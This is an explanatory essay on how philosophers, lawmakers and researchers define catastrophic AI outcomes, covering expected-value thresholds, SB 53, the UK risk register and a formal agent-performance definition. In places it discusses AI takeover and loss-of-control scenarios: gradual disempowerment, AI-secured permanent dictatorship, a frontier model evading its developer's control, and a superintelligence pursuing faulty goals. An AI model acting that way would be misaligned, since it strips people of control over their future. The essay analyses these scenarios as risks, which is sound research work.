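# Defining catastrophic AI outcomes by lost value or by measured harm

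## Two ways to say what counts as a catastrophe

Researchers, forecasters and legislators set very different thresholds for calling an artificial intelligence (AI) outcome catastrophic. The academic paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order as examples. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation).

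An outcome-based definition counts an outcome as catastrophic if the world loses enough value, whatever the cause. Philosophers and people who study humanity's long-run future mostly use such definitions. A harm-based definition counts an event as catastrophic or serious when listed harms, such as deaths or property damage, occur or pass a threshold. Laws and incident reporting use harm-based definitions. Two imaginary cases show how differently the two kinds of definition can classify the same event.

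In one case, a small group uses an AI model to help make a chemical weapon and releases it in a railway station, killing sixty people. The police arrest the group, the hospitals cope, and within a few years life in the city is much as it was before.

In the other, companies, governments and households hand more and more decisions to AI systems over several decades, usually for sensible reasons, until people can no longer change the direction of their own society or regain the power to do so. No such attack happens, no single incident kills anyone, and most people may even live comfortably.

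The attack meets a harm-based definition that counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths. This number is a threshold, a fixed amount at which the classification changes. An event that causes 50 deaths doesn't qualify, while events that cause 51 and 50,000 deaths both do and are classified the same way. Applying the definition mainly requires counting the deaths, with some work to establish what caused them.

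Under an outcome-based definition, the attack falls far short of a catastrophe. Such definitions pick out what is usually called an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future, with or without extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that even a civilisation-wide disaster can fall short of this if people survive, keep or rebuild enough of their civilisation, and keep or regain a real say in what happens next. Sixty deaths in one city do not prevent any of these. The attack would count only if it led to something far larger, such as a war from which the world never recovered.

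The slow loss of control counts as a catastrophe by lost value but not by measured harm. It has no death toll or property damage, and nobody could say when it happened. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent human disempowerment, along with extinction and irreversible collapse, as one of three extreme endpoints, and they note that it need not begin with an acute disaster.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence over economies and states. They argue that both serve people fairly well at present partly because they depend on human work. Firms that keep humans in charge would lose to firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure that its citizens were represented. In the milder version of their scenario, which involves no deaths, people stay wealthy but their influence over the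 economy shrinks. The authors call even this "an enormous loss of human potential". In the harsher version, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a similar account, in which many local and often rational decisions to delegate add up to a loss that may be irreversible.

Whether anything like this will happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. Calling the outcome a catastrophe also depends on a judgement about value, and a reader who cares only about living standards might see little wrong with a comfortable society that people no longer control. But a definition has to classify the case whether or not it is likely, and under a definition based on deaths it would not be a catastrophe, however much people had lost.

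### The measure and the mechanism

The contrast so far combines two questions. The first is whether to measure value or a list of harms. The second is whether the mechanism matters, meaning how AI causes the bad outcome, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a slow loss of human influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), sorts risks by cause into deliberate misuse, AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and effects that emerge as society comes to depend on AI. It then sorts the same risks by severity. Anyone writing a definition can likewise choose what to measure and decide separately how much to restrict the cause. This gives four combinations, each with a real example.

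Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, whatever its cause. Her examples of non-extinction catastrophes include a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

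Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a free and flourishing future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0. If the free future has a probability of 90%, the expected value is 90. If a regime then seizes the whole world, and people have only a 1% chance of overthrowing it, the expected value drops to 1. By this definition, the seizure is a catastrophe on the day it happens, even if a revolt later succeeds. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed unit for the value of the future. The definition also has a vague threshold, because Greaves leaves the size of a "large fraction" open. It might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

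**Value lost through AI failure.** Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also measure value, but they count only the effects of deploying an AI agent, a system that takes actions in some environment. They compare how things go with the agent to how they would have gone without it. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the world worse than it would otherwise have been, but they point out that this is hardly catastrophic. They have in mind an agent that undoes the benefits people have built up over time, and their definition gives the degree to which it undoes them. A nuclear war in which AI played no part would fall outside the definition. The restriction is fairly loose, though, since any route from the agent to the loss counts.

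Engineers and emergency planners defined "catastrophic" with numbers long before AI policy adopted the word. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores the impact of each national risk from 1 to 5, where 5 is "catastrophic". Example indicators for that level are more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. The same scale applies to a pandemic, a failure of the electricity grid and a nuclear accident. The government calls this a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, because hospitals and emergency services have to prepare for mass casualties whatever causes them. The score also covers other harms, such as disruption to essential services and environmental damage.

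Under SB 53, deaths, injuries or damage count as catastrophic only if they arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does something on a short list, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or evading its developer's control.

In this law, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. This is another threshold, but it measures the computation used in training and doesn't directly measure danger. Legislators chose it to cover the most advanced systems and spare smaller companies, and they acknowledged in the same text that models below it may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

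Applied to the two opening cases, the four definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Attack that kills 60 | Permanent loss of control without deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Value, any cause (Greaves) | No | Yes, if the loss of value is large enough |
| Value, through AI failure (Marklund and colleagues) | Hardly: a loss, but small in degree | Yes in principle, if deploying the agent caused it |
| Deaths, any cause (UK government) | Not on deaths alone: 60 scores 3 out of 5 | Outside the scale |
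| Deaths, through listed AI conduct (SB 53, in AGORA) | Yes, if a frontier model gave expert-level help | No |

Whether the slow loss of control counts as a catastrophe depends on the choice of measure, because it would not count under any death threshold, however low. The UK register comes closest to reflecting this. It covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists the evolving impact of AI among the "chronic" risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, without a score from 1 to 5.

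The choice of mechanism matters more for the attack. If the group had made the same weapon with help from a human chemist, or from an AI model just under the 10^26 threshold, the attack would still have killed 60 people and received the same UK score, but it would no longer fit the definition in SB 53. That result is reasonable for a law about developers of frontier models, but poor for a hospital planner. Two people may also disagree about whether an event was "an AI catastrophe" while agreeing entirely about how bad it was.

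### What a definition is for

Definitions differ largely because they serve different purposes. Someone who sets research priorities needs a broad definition, since any danger it leaves out may go unstudied. Greaves starts from the simplest candidate, human extinction, and rejects it as too narrow because people who study these risks worry just as much about similarly bad outcomes that leave survivors. Some vagueness is tolerable here, because no one is penalized for misjudging a borderline case. But Greaves describes a trade-off between breadth and detail, in which more descriptive wording is more informative about the cases that matter in practice but covers fewer cases overall.

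To score forecasts of a catastrophe by 2035, a judge must be able to tell in 2035 whether one has happened. A definition based on the value people actually lose is badly suited to this. In Greaves's example of a totalitarian takeover with the help of AI, an observer soon afterwards could not know for certain that the regime was permanent, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. A definition based on expected value lets the judge decide without waiting to see how much value is lost, but the judge must then decide what probabilities the evidence supports, and reasonable judges may differ. A death toll by a certain date is much easier to check, even where it is a poor measure of what the forecaster cares about.

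A law, by contrast, is written for the firms that must obey it and the regulators who enforce it. A firm needs to know in advance whether it is covered and what will trigger a duty, and a regulator needs to be able to prove a breach. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, a term that covers several kinds of event, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A firm could not establish within 15 days that humanity had lost a large fraction of its expected value. The law also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Besides similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of interested parties, the department must consider whether a firm can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply, how simple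 that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The drafters' preference for things that people can count is even plainer in these criteria, although they concern who falls under the law, not what counts as a catastrophe.

A catastrophe threshold would be far too high for recording incidents. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, documents over 1,000 instances of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions. Almost none of these would meet a threshold of 50 deaths. Such a collection needs comparable records so that readers can set one year or one kind of failure beside another. The UK government gives the same reason for its standard scales, which let planners compare a flood with a cyberattack. In California, every report of a critical safety incident must include the date, the reasons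 the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of its model. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of the reports it has reviewed.

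## Defining catastrophe by the loss of value

Greaves surveys four ways to measure a lost future: by extinction, by the value that people actually lose, by the value they could have expected, and by humanity's potential. Each seems to give the wrong result in some imaginary case, and that case usually suggests what to try next.

### Extinction

A definition by extinction is easy to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with one, defining an existential catastrophe as anything that ends the existence of our descendants. They like its clear boundary and advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is all they mean. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, cites a broader definition that also covers irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but considers only scenarios that bear on extinction. People can also agree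 that an outcome is extinction while disagreeing about how bad it is. *Democratising Risk* similarly proposes separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction.

Greaves words the definition as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She counts only premature extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day run out of usable energy. She does not tie the definition to *Homo sapiens*. If people evolved into another species, or gave way to machines with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, the world would not necessarily lose anything that matters. Because the definition refers to life that originated on Earth, a move to other planets would not count as a catastrophe, but extinction would still count if unrelated aliens survived.

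The word "sentient" matters. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) imagines machines that replace biological minds and build a rich and capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

Defining catastrophe as extinction can pick out the wrong event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everyone dies. Under this definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the regime had done most of the damage long before, and something was sure to kill everyone eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took power.

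Greaves therefore uses extinction only as a standard of comparison. Any event about as bad as premature extinction counts as a catastrophe, whether or not anyone survives. This definition picks out very bad events only if extinction is itself very bad, which some ethical views deny.

On the views that do make extinction very bad, most of the loss is usually the future that never happens. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. The two wars differ by only about 1% in deaths at the time, but he thought the difference between them was much greater, because only the second ends human history. By Bostrom's rough estimate, extinction would prevent at least 10^16 lives of normal length if a billion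 people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years.

### Value that people actually lose

The next candidate definition is based directly on the value of humanity's future. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. Greaves measures the total as the value that would be lost if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. Because this is a difference between two futures, it doesn't require deciding what a future worth exactly zero would look like. The total includes what people do for animals and other beings, but excludes, for example, the pleasures of aliens whom humanity never meets, since those would continue either way.

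Nobody can verify such a loss soon after the event. The definition can also, oddly, count a small act as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road, which slightly changes the timing of other people's lives and therefore which people are later born. A century later, the result is a permanent worldwide tyranny, and most of the future's value is lost.

Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but does not think it refutes the definition. The definition gives nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians, because nobody could have foreseen the tyranny, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to one. Still, it seems more natural to call the help a harmless act that happened to cause a catastrophe.

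One way to try to get that result is to count only the losses that belong to the event itself, but this would rule out the main examples of existential catastrophe. If a regime seizes the world, the suffering that day may be terrible, but nearly all of the loss comes afterwards. The restriction works fairly well for ordinary disasters, since the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 are part of what people mean by "the tsunami".

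A better fix is to require that the event lead to the loss predictably, or at least that it would still do so if the starting conditions were slightly different. This excludes the road crossing. It also comes close to measuring expected value, which Greaves suggests may be the more natural approach.

### Expected value and the threshold α

Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider another tyrannical takeover, one that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent, so a definition that requires permanent loss would exclude the takeover. Yet it seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the others. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead propose counting any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value".

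Greaves calls her version of the case "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" and puts the chance of escape at around 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 before the takeover, extinction is worth 0, a lasting dictatorship is worth 5, and an escape restores the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is 99% of 5 plus 1% of 100, or 5.95, so the takeover has destroyed about 94% of the expected value.

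To say whether that is enough, Greaves uses a threshold, α (alpha), which is the fraction that an event has to destroy. Let EV be the expected value as things stand, EV(C) the expected value on the supposition that event C happens, and EV(X) the expected value on the supposition that humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × [EV − EV(X)]

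In words, C qualifies if it lowers expected value by more than a fraction α of what immediate painless extinction would cost. In the example, the left side is 94.05 and the bracket is 100, so the takeover qualifies at α = 90%. It would not qualify at 95%. Greaves thinks it appropriate to leave α vague, since the concept is vague too. How much the choice between 90% and 50% matters depends on the case:

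| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Qualifies at α = 90% | Qualifies at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 86% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 43 | 57% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 52.5 | 48% | No | No |

With α at 90%, the dictatorship stops counting as an existential catastrophe once the chance of escape exceeds about 5%. With α at 50%, it counts until that chance reaches about 47%, so anyone who chooses 50% has to accept that a regime with almost even odds of falling can be an existential catastrophe.

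If people do escape, the expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The takeover would still count as a catastrophe, followed by a eucatastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count losing the hope of escape as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the remaining expected value. This is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. With the numbers above, the expected value would fall from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%. If a lasting dictatorship were worth 0, the expected value would fall from 1 to 0. The threshold is a fraction of what is still at stake, so in a world already close to ruin, an event can qualify by destroying an amount that would hardly have mattered before.

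Losses smaller than α raise a different problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and the future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95, so people should refuse. But a 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe at either value of α, so anyone who aims only to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe will accept.

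Bostrom proposed that aim under the name "maxipok", though only as a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* also quotes his view that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the same argument, thinks that they mostly do, because most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. This is an intuition, and the commenter grants that there are exceptions. The example gives anyone writing a definition a reason not to treat everything below the threshold as minor.

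### Conditioning and imaging

An expected value depends on probabilities, so a definition that uses expected value must specify where the probabilities come from. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence available to a particular person at a particular time supports each possible future. The evidence may support a conclusion that the person has failed to draw. Two people with different evidence may also both be right when they reach different verdicts on the same event.

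Bostrom has something similar in mind when he speaks of the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have. He writes that an empty cave is unsafe if nobody can tell whether a lion lives in it. By the same reasoning, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk. Some people feared at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, which was physically impossible.

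Greaves takes the probabilities as they stand, supposes that the event happens, and works out the expected value on that supposition. Waiting for the event and seeing how far the evidence then lowers expected value would not always work, because after extinction nobody is left to have any evidence, and a regime may hide that it is permanent. There are two ways to work out expected value on such a supposition.

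Conditioning, the usual way to take account of news, discards every possibility in which the reported event does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they again add up to 100%. But bad news about a catastrophe can then count as a catastrophe itself. Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms, and people have good reason to hope that it will win. However, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, which only its inner circle knows at first but everyone later finds out.

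Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only informed people of it. Suppose the values are the same as before and the evidence before the discovery gives the resistance a 90% chance of success. The expected value is then 90% of 100 plus 10% of 5, or 90.5. Conditioning on the discovery of practically conclusive evidence leaves only futures in which the regime lasts, so the expected value falls to 5. This is a drop of about 94%, so the discovery qualifies as an existential catastrophe even at α = 90%.

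Imaging evaluates an event by what it would bring about. The probability of each possibility in which the event does not happen moves to the possibilities that would have come about if it had happened, and whatever the event does not affect stays the same. Discovering that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the futures in which the resistance wins keep their 90% probability, although in those futures people have now found convincing but misleading evidence. If the discovery does not itself weaken the resistance, the expected value stays at 90.5 and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

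The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Taking one box is good evidence that the large sum is there, but does not cause it to be there. Taking one box therefore looks better if the player conditions on each choice, while taking both looks better if the player images on each choice.

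Greaves leans towards imaging because she would like to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe but not a catastrophe itself. She does not insist on it. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably do no practical harm, because people could not make such a discovery less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

Imaging still requires a careful description of the event. Suppose the expected value of the future was 100 before a dictatorship took over. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", and the resistance has a 90% chance of success on the evidence, the expected value falls only to 90.5, and the takeover does not qualify as a catastrophe. If the event is "a dictatorship that AI has made permanent takes over", the expected value falls to 5, and the takeover does qualify. Anyone judging a real takeover would have to say which description they were using.

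Past events cause a further difficulty. Suppose that a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and that everyone has known this ever since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the tyranny, so supposing that it happened does not lower the expected value. The tyranny then seems not to count as an existential catastrophe, which is absurd. The natural answer is to use the probabilities from just before it began. Greaves adds that Bayesian accounts of scientific evidence have a similar problem with data that scientists already know, and she expects a solution to one problem to work for the other. Anyone judging a past event should state the date of the evidence they are using.

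### Chances that do not depend on evidence

Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, the odds in the world itself regardless of what anyone knows. Greaves develops this into a rival account, in which an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if expected value is lower under the later chances than under the earlier ones, by more than a fraction α of the loss that immediate extinction would have caused. In the secret lock-in, the chance of recovery falls sharply when the regime becomes permanent and does not change when people find out. The definition also handles the tyranny of 2010, because it compares the chances before the tyranny with those after it.

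These chances are hard to define. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the future that comes about had a probability of 1 all along, and no event changes the expected value. The account therefore needs chances at a higher level of description. In this sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic. President Kennedy used a similar sense of chance when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

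But there are many higher levels, from chemistry to the social sciences, and Greaves sees no obvious way to say which one matters. She prefers evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but accepts that others may reasonably choose differently.

### Potential

Most of the literature refers to lost potential instead. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2012 definition adds that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for "desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition doesn't mention extinction because extinction destroys all potential. In a 2019 talk, Ord described two other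 ways to lose that potential. In "a world in ruins", civilisation collapses and can never recover, and in "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime keeps itself in power indefinitely.

Humanity can lose its potential without any visible disaster. Bostrom's 2012 paper includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could have achieved. It also includes "flawed realization", in which humanity gets that far but can only ever achieve a small part of the value that was possible. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a similar view from Ord, that an event that merely fixed civilisation in its present state would count as a catastrophe if much more was possible. Ord compares it to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at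 once, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

All of this depends on what "potential" means. Ord deliberately leaves it undefined, as Convergence Analysis notes, so Greaves tries three readings.

The simplest reading is the value of the best future still possible. Under that reading, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape causes no loss, because the best attainable future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, even though the expected value falls by about 94%. A chance of one in a billion would give the same result. Greaves adds that the chance may never be exactly zero, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity even after extinction. In that case, the best possible future never gets worse, and no event counts as an existential catastrophe.

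The best-case reading can also overstate a loss. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of one worth 1,000, for an expected value of 109. An event that rules out only the better future, leaving one worth 100, lowers the expected value by about 8% but the value of the best possible future by 90%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the related point that if Bostrom's definition uses the most optimistic future as its standard of comparison, then merely failing to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe.

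Ord clearly does not want the best-case verdict on the dictatorship. He includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery" in the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, and says only that very little of humanity's potential remains. Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by adding "the vast majority of" to the definition. The phrase works much as α does for expected value.

Another reading, which Ord also considers, is the value that humanity could expect if it followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people fear, such as a permanent world dictatorship, are catastrophic precisely because nobody expects humanity to act so well. Assuming ideal conduct therefore leaves out what makes these scenarios catastrophic.

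The remaining reading is that potential means expected value. Greaves concludes that a definition by potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one by expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term. She admits that the argument is not conclusive. She rejects two readings and accepts a third, but there may be a fourth. Still, anyone who uses "potential" in a definition to mean something else should at least say what happens in the case with the 1% chance.

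### Permanence

Bostrom's definitions have always required a permanent loss. In 2002 he described a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as extremely horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover. The formula with α has no such requirement, and Greaves gives an admittedly unrealistic case to show why someone might want to add one. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who all live in unrelieved torture, more than the expected number of people who will live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

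With enough victims, this lowers expected value by as much as extinction would, so it passes the test. Greaves would still allow a definition to exclude it, because in all the cases that worry people in practice, the loss extends over the whole future. One way to exclude it is to require that, for every later date, the event has destroyed a large fraction of the value expected from that date onwards. The sadist case fails this condition for any date after 2200. Excluding the case is a matter of focus and does not mean that it is less bad. Someone mainly concerned with extreme suffering has good reason to leave the condition out.

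The condition needs to use the probabilities people had at the time of the event. If it required the loss to actually last, we would again have to say that a dictatorship that fell after fifty years was never an existential catastrophe. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape meets the condition when judged at the time of the takeover, because the value expected from every later date has fallen steeply.

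Greaves's preferred definition includes permanence, evidential probabilities, imaging, and a fraction measured against immediate painless extinction. She also accepts a version that measures actual value instead of expected value.

### Definitions that name no mechanism

None of these definitions mentions a weapon, an accident or AI, so they have the advantage of also covering dangers that nobody has thought of. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks by outcome. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and in "crunches" human life continues but can never develop much further. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and in "whimpers" such a civilisation slowly loses what people value. He listed "something unforeseen" under each heading because he thought it foolish to assume that anyone had imagined every serious risk. A definition that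 listed mechanisms would exclude unforeseen risks until somebody amended it.

His list also shows that one mechanism can lead to several outcomes. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people, appears among the bangs because it might kill everyone, and among the shrieks because it might take over and carry out its faulty goals. Classifying the risks by mechanism would put both cases in the same category.

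Slow changes also qualify, since humanity could lose its potential gradually or without anyone noticing, as Convergence Analysis points out. Ord dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return. If climate change made a disaster in a later century all but certain, the existential catastrophe would occur when that disaster became unavoidable, even if the worst effects came long afterwards.

People who study AI can still use the concept and restrict the cause themselves. Greaves allows for such a restriction, and gives poorly managed new technology as an example of a cause that a definition might name. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's idea of existential catastrophe to distinguish between "strict" loss of control over AI, after which recovery is impossible, and less absolute "bounded" forms.

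Sienicki and Sienicki study only outcomes that come about through AI. They do not combine their three endpoints, which include extinction, into one number, so the endpoints need not share a scale. A formula based on expected value requires a single scale, so somebody has to decide that a lasting dictatorship is worth 5 and not 15. At 15, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would destroy about 84% of expected value and would no longer qualify at α = 90%.

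## A formal definition for AI agents

To prove theorems about when AI agents cause catastrophes, researchers need a mathematical definition of catastrophe. Theorists usually measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, and sometimes how close it comes to the worst. Marklund and colleagues argue that neither measure distinguishes a disappointing agent from a disastrous one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's future is worth 10 if nobody deploys an agent, and that a perfect agent could make it worth 1,000. One agent raises the value to 20. Another ruins the town, reducing the value to 0. Measured against the best result, the two agents look almost equally bad, because the first falls 980 short and the second 1,000 short, even though the first doubled the value of the town's future. They still look alike if we divide each loss by the distance between the best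 and worst results. If the worst is −1,000, the first agent loses 49% of that distance and the second loses 50%.

Calling performance catastrophic only when it is as bad as possible would be too narrow a definition. Few people who worry about AI expect it to produce exactly what humans hate most. They worry more about an agent that destroys nearly everything people value while pursuing some unrelated goal, and that outcome would still be far better than the worst case.

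### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. In their model, every state of the world has a reward based on the designer's preferences. The value of a course of events is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less.

Baseline value is the value expected if the designer never deploys the agent. It includes the improvements people would probably make on their own.

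Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences, so knowing one does not help predict the other. Of all the courses of events that meet this condition, the definition uses the one with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe.

Requiring only independence would be too weak. Somebody could draw up a plan for a pleasant city with parks before learning anything about a particular designer. Because that plan is fixed in advance, it is independent of everything, but it would still score well if most designers like parks. A very short program could not contain such a plan.

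Both values are averages over the designer's uncertainty, since no designer can fully describe the world or their own preferences. The definition could also use an outside observer's uncertainty, but not the agent's. An agent's initial beliefs are part of its design, so using them would mean judging a badly designed agent by its own mistaken beliefs.

The definition uses a number η (eta) between 0 and 1. An agent's performance V is its expected value, and it is η-catastrophic if

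V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

At η = 0 the right side is baseline value, and at η = 1 it is orthogonal value. Rearranging gives the largest η that applies, which is the share of the gap that the agent has destroyed:

degree = (baseline value − V) / (baseline value − orthogonal value)

An agent that changes nothing is therefore "0-catastrophic", even though it is harmless. The definition makes sense only if baseline value is higher than orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues do not say how large η must be for an agent to count as simply "catastrophic", so anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold, as with Greaves's α.

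### A world small enough to calculate

To show how the two values work, Marklund and colleagues use a 48-by-48 grid of squares whose opposite edges join. The state of the world is a position on this grid. One square is the best place to be and another is the worst, and either could be anywhere. The reward is close to 1 near the best square, close to −1 near the worst, and about 0 in most other places.

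The world starts fairly near the best square, because people have already spent time improving it. Without an agent, the world moves one square closer at each step with 80% probability and otherwise stays put. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before.

If the world stayed at its starting position, its value would be about 4.1. People can expect to add about 3.7 by improving it, so the baseline value is about 7.8. Orthogonal value is 0. Any given square is as likely to be near the worst place as near the best, so a path chosen without regard to the designer's preferences has a value of 0 on average.

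The paper stops at the two reference values and scores no agents. These scores are illustrations:

| What the agent does | Value | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves things as they would have been | 7.8 | 0 |
| Makes things slightly worse | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| Freezes the world at its starting position | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Reaches the cut-off for η = 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Undoes all past and expected progress | 0 | 1 |
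| Seeks out the worst square | −2 | 1 |

The agent that freezes the world prevents improvement without destroying anything that exists. It still comes close to the halfway mark because almost half of the baseline value lies in progress that people have yet to make. The last two rows have the same degree because η stops at 1. Someone mainly concerned with extreme suffering would want a scale that continues below orthogonal value.

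### Why losing the whole gap is a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues concede that a designer might not recognise any path through the grid as a catastrophe. Their next example is closer to ordinary life and uses Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. They imagine a world of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. A player spends a long time building a city and then considers bringing in an AI agent to help. The player has in mind an ideal city and the city they would hate most. For someone with a phobia of spiders, the most hated city might be one where every building looks like a giant spider.

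If every cell is filled at random, a Python program can describe the distribution in only 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening and the word "return". The result would almost certainly contain no houses or parks, so the player would have lost everything. But it would almost certainly contain no spider buildings either, so it would be much better than the worst case.

The simplest distribution cannot need a longer program than this one. Marklund and colleagues think a program of 12 symbols or fewer is very unlikely to describe something the player would like, because it would have to specify features of a good city, which takes more symbols. A program that short can't describe spider buildings either. So whatever the simplest distribution is, a world drawn from it would lack the city, and losing a city that took so long to build is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

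The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the player's ideal city. The simplest course of events might then be the best one, and the definition would fail. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect every commonly used language to lead to the same conclusion as Python. They also prove that a distribution with a short description can assign only a small probability to any state that needs a long description. But the bound contains a constant that varies with the language, so it does not rule out the pathological cases. They leave open why states that are simple to describe in ordinary languages are so rarely desirable.

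### A fixed cut-off

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also uses η, but for a level of value that isn't measured against a baseline. An agent's way of valuing states of the world is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at or below η as the agent's power to pursue its goals grows without limit. This must hold whatever the initial probabilities and whatever method the agent uses. "Catastrophic" without a number means that human value falls to its lowest possible level.

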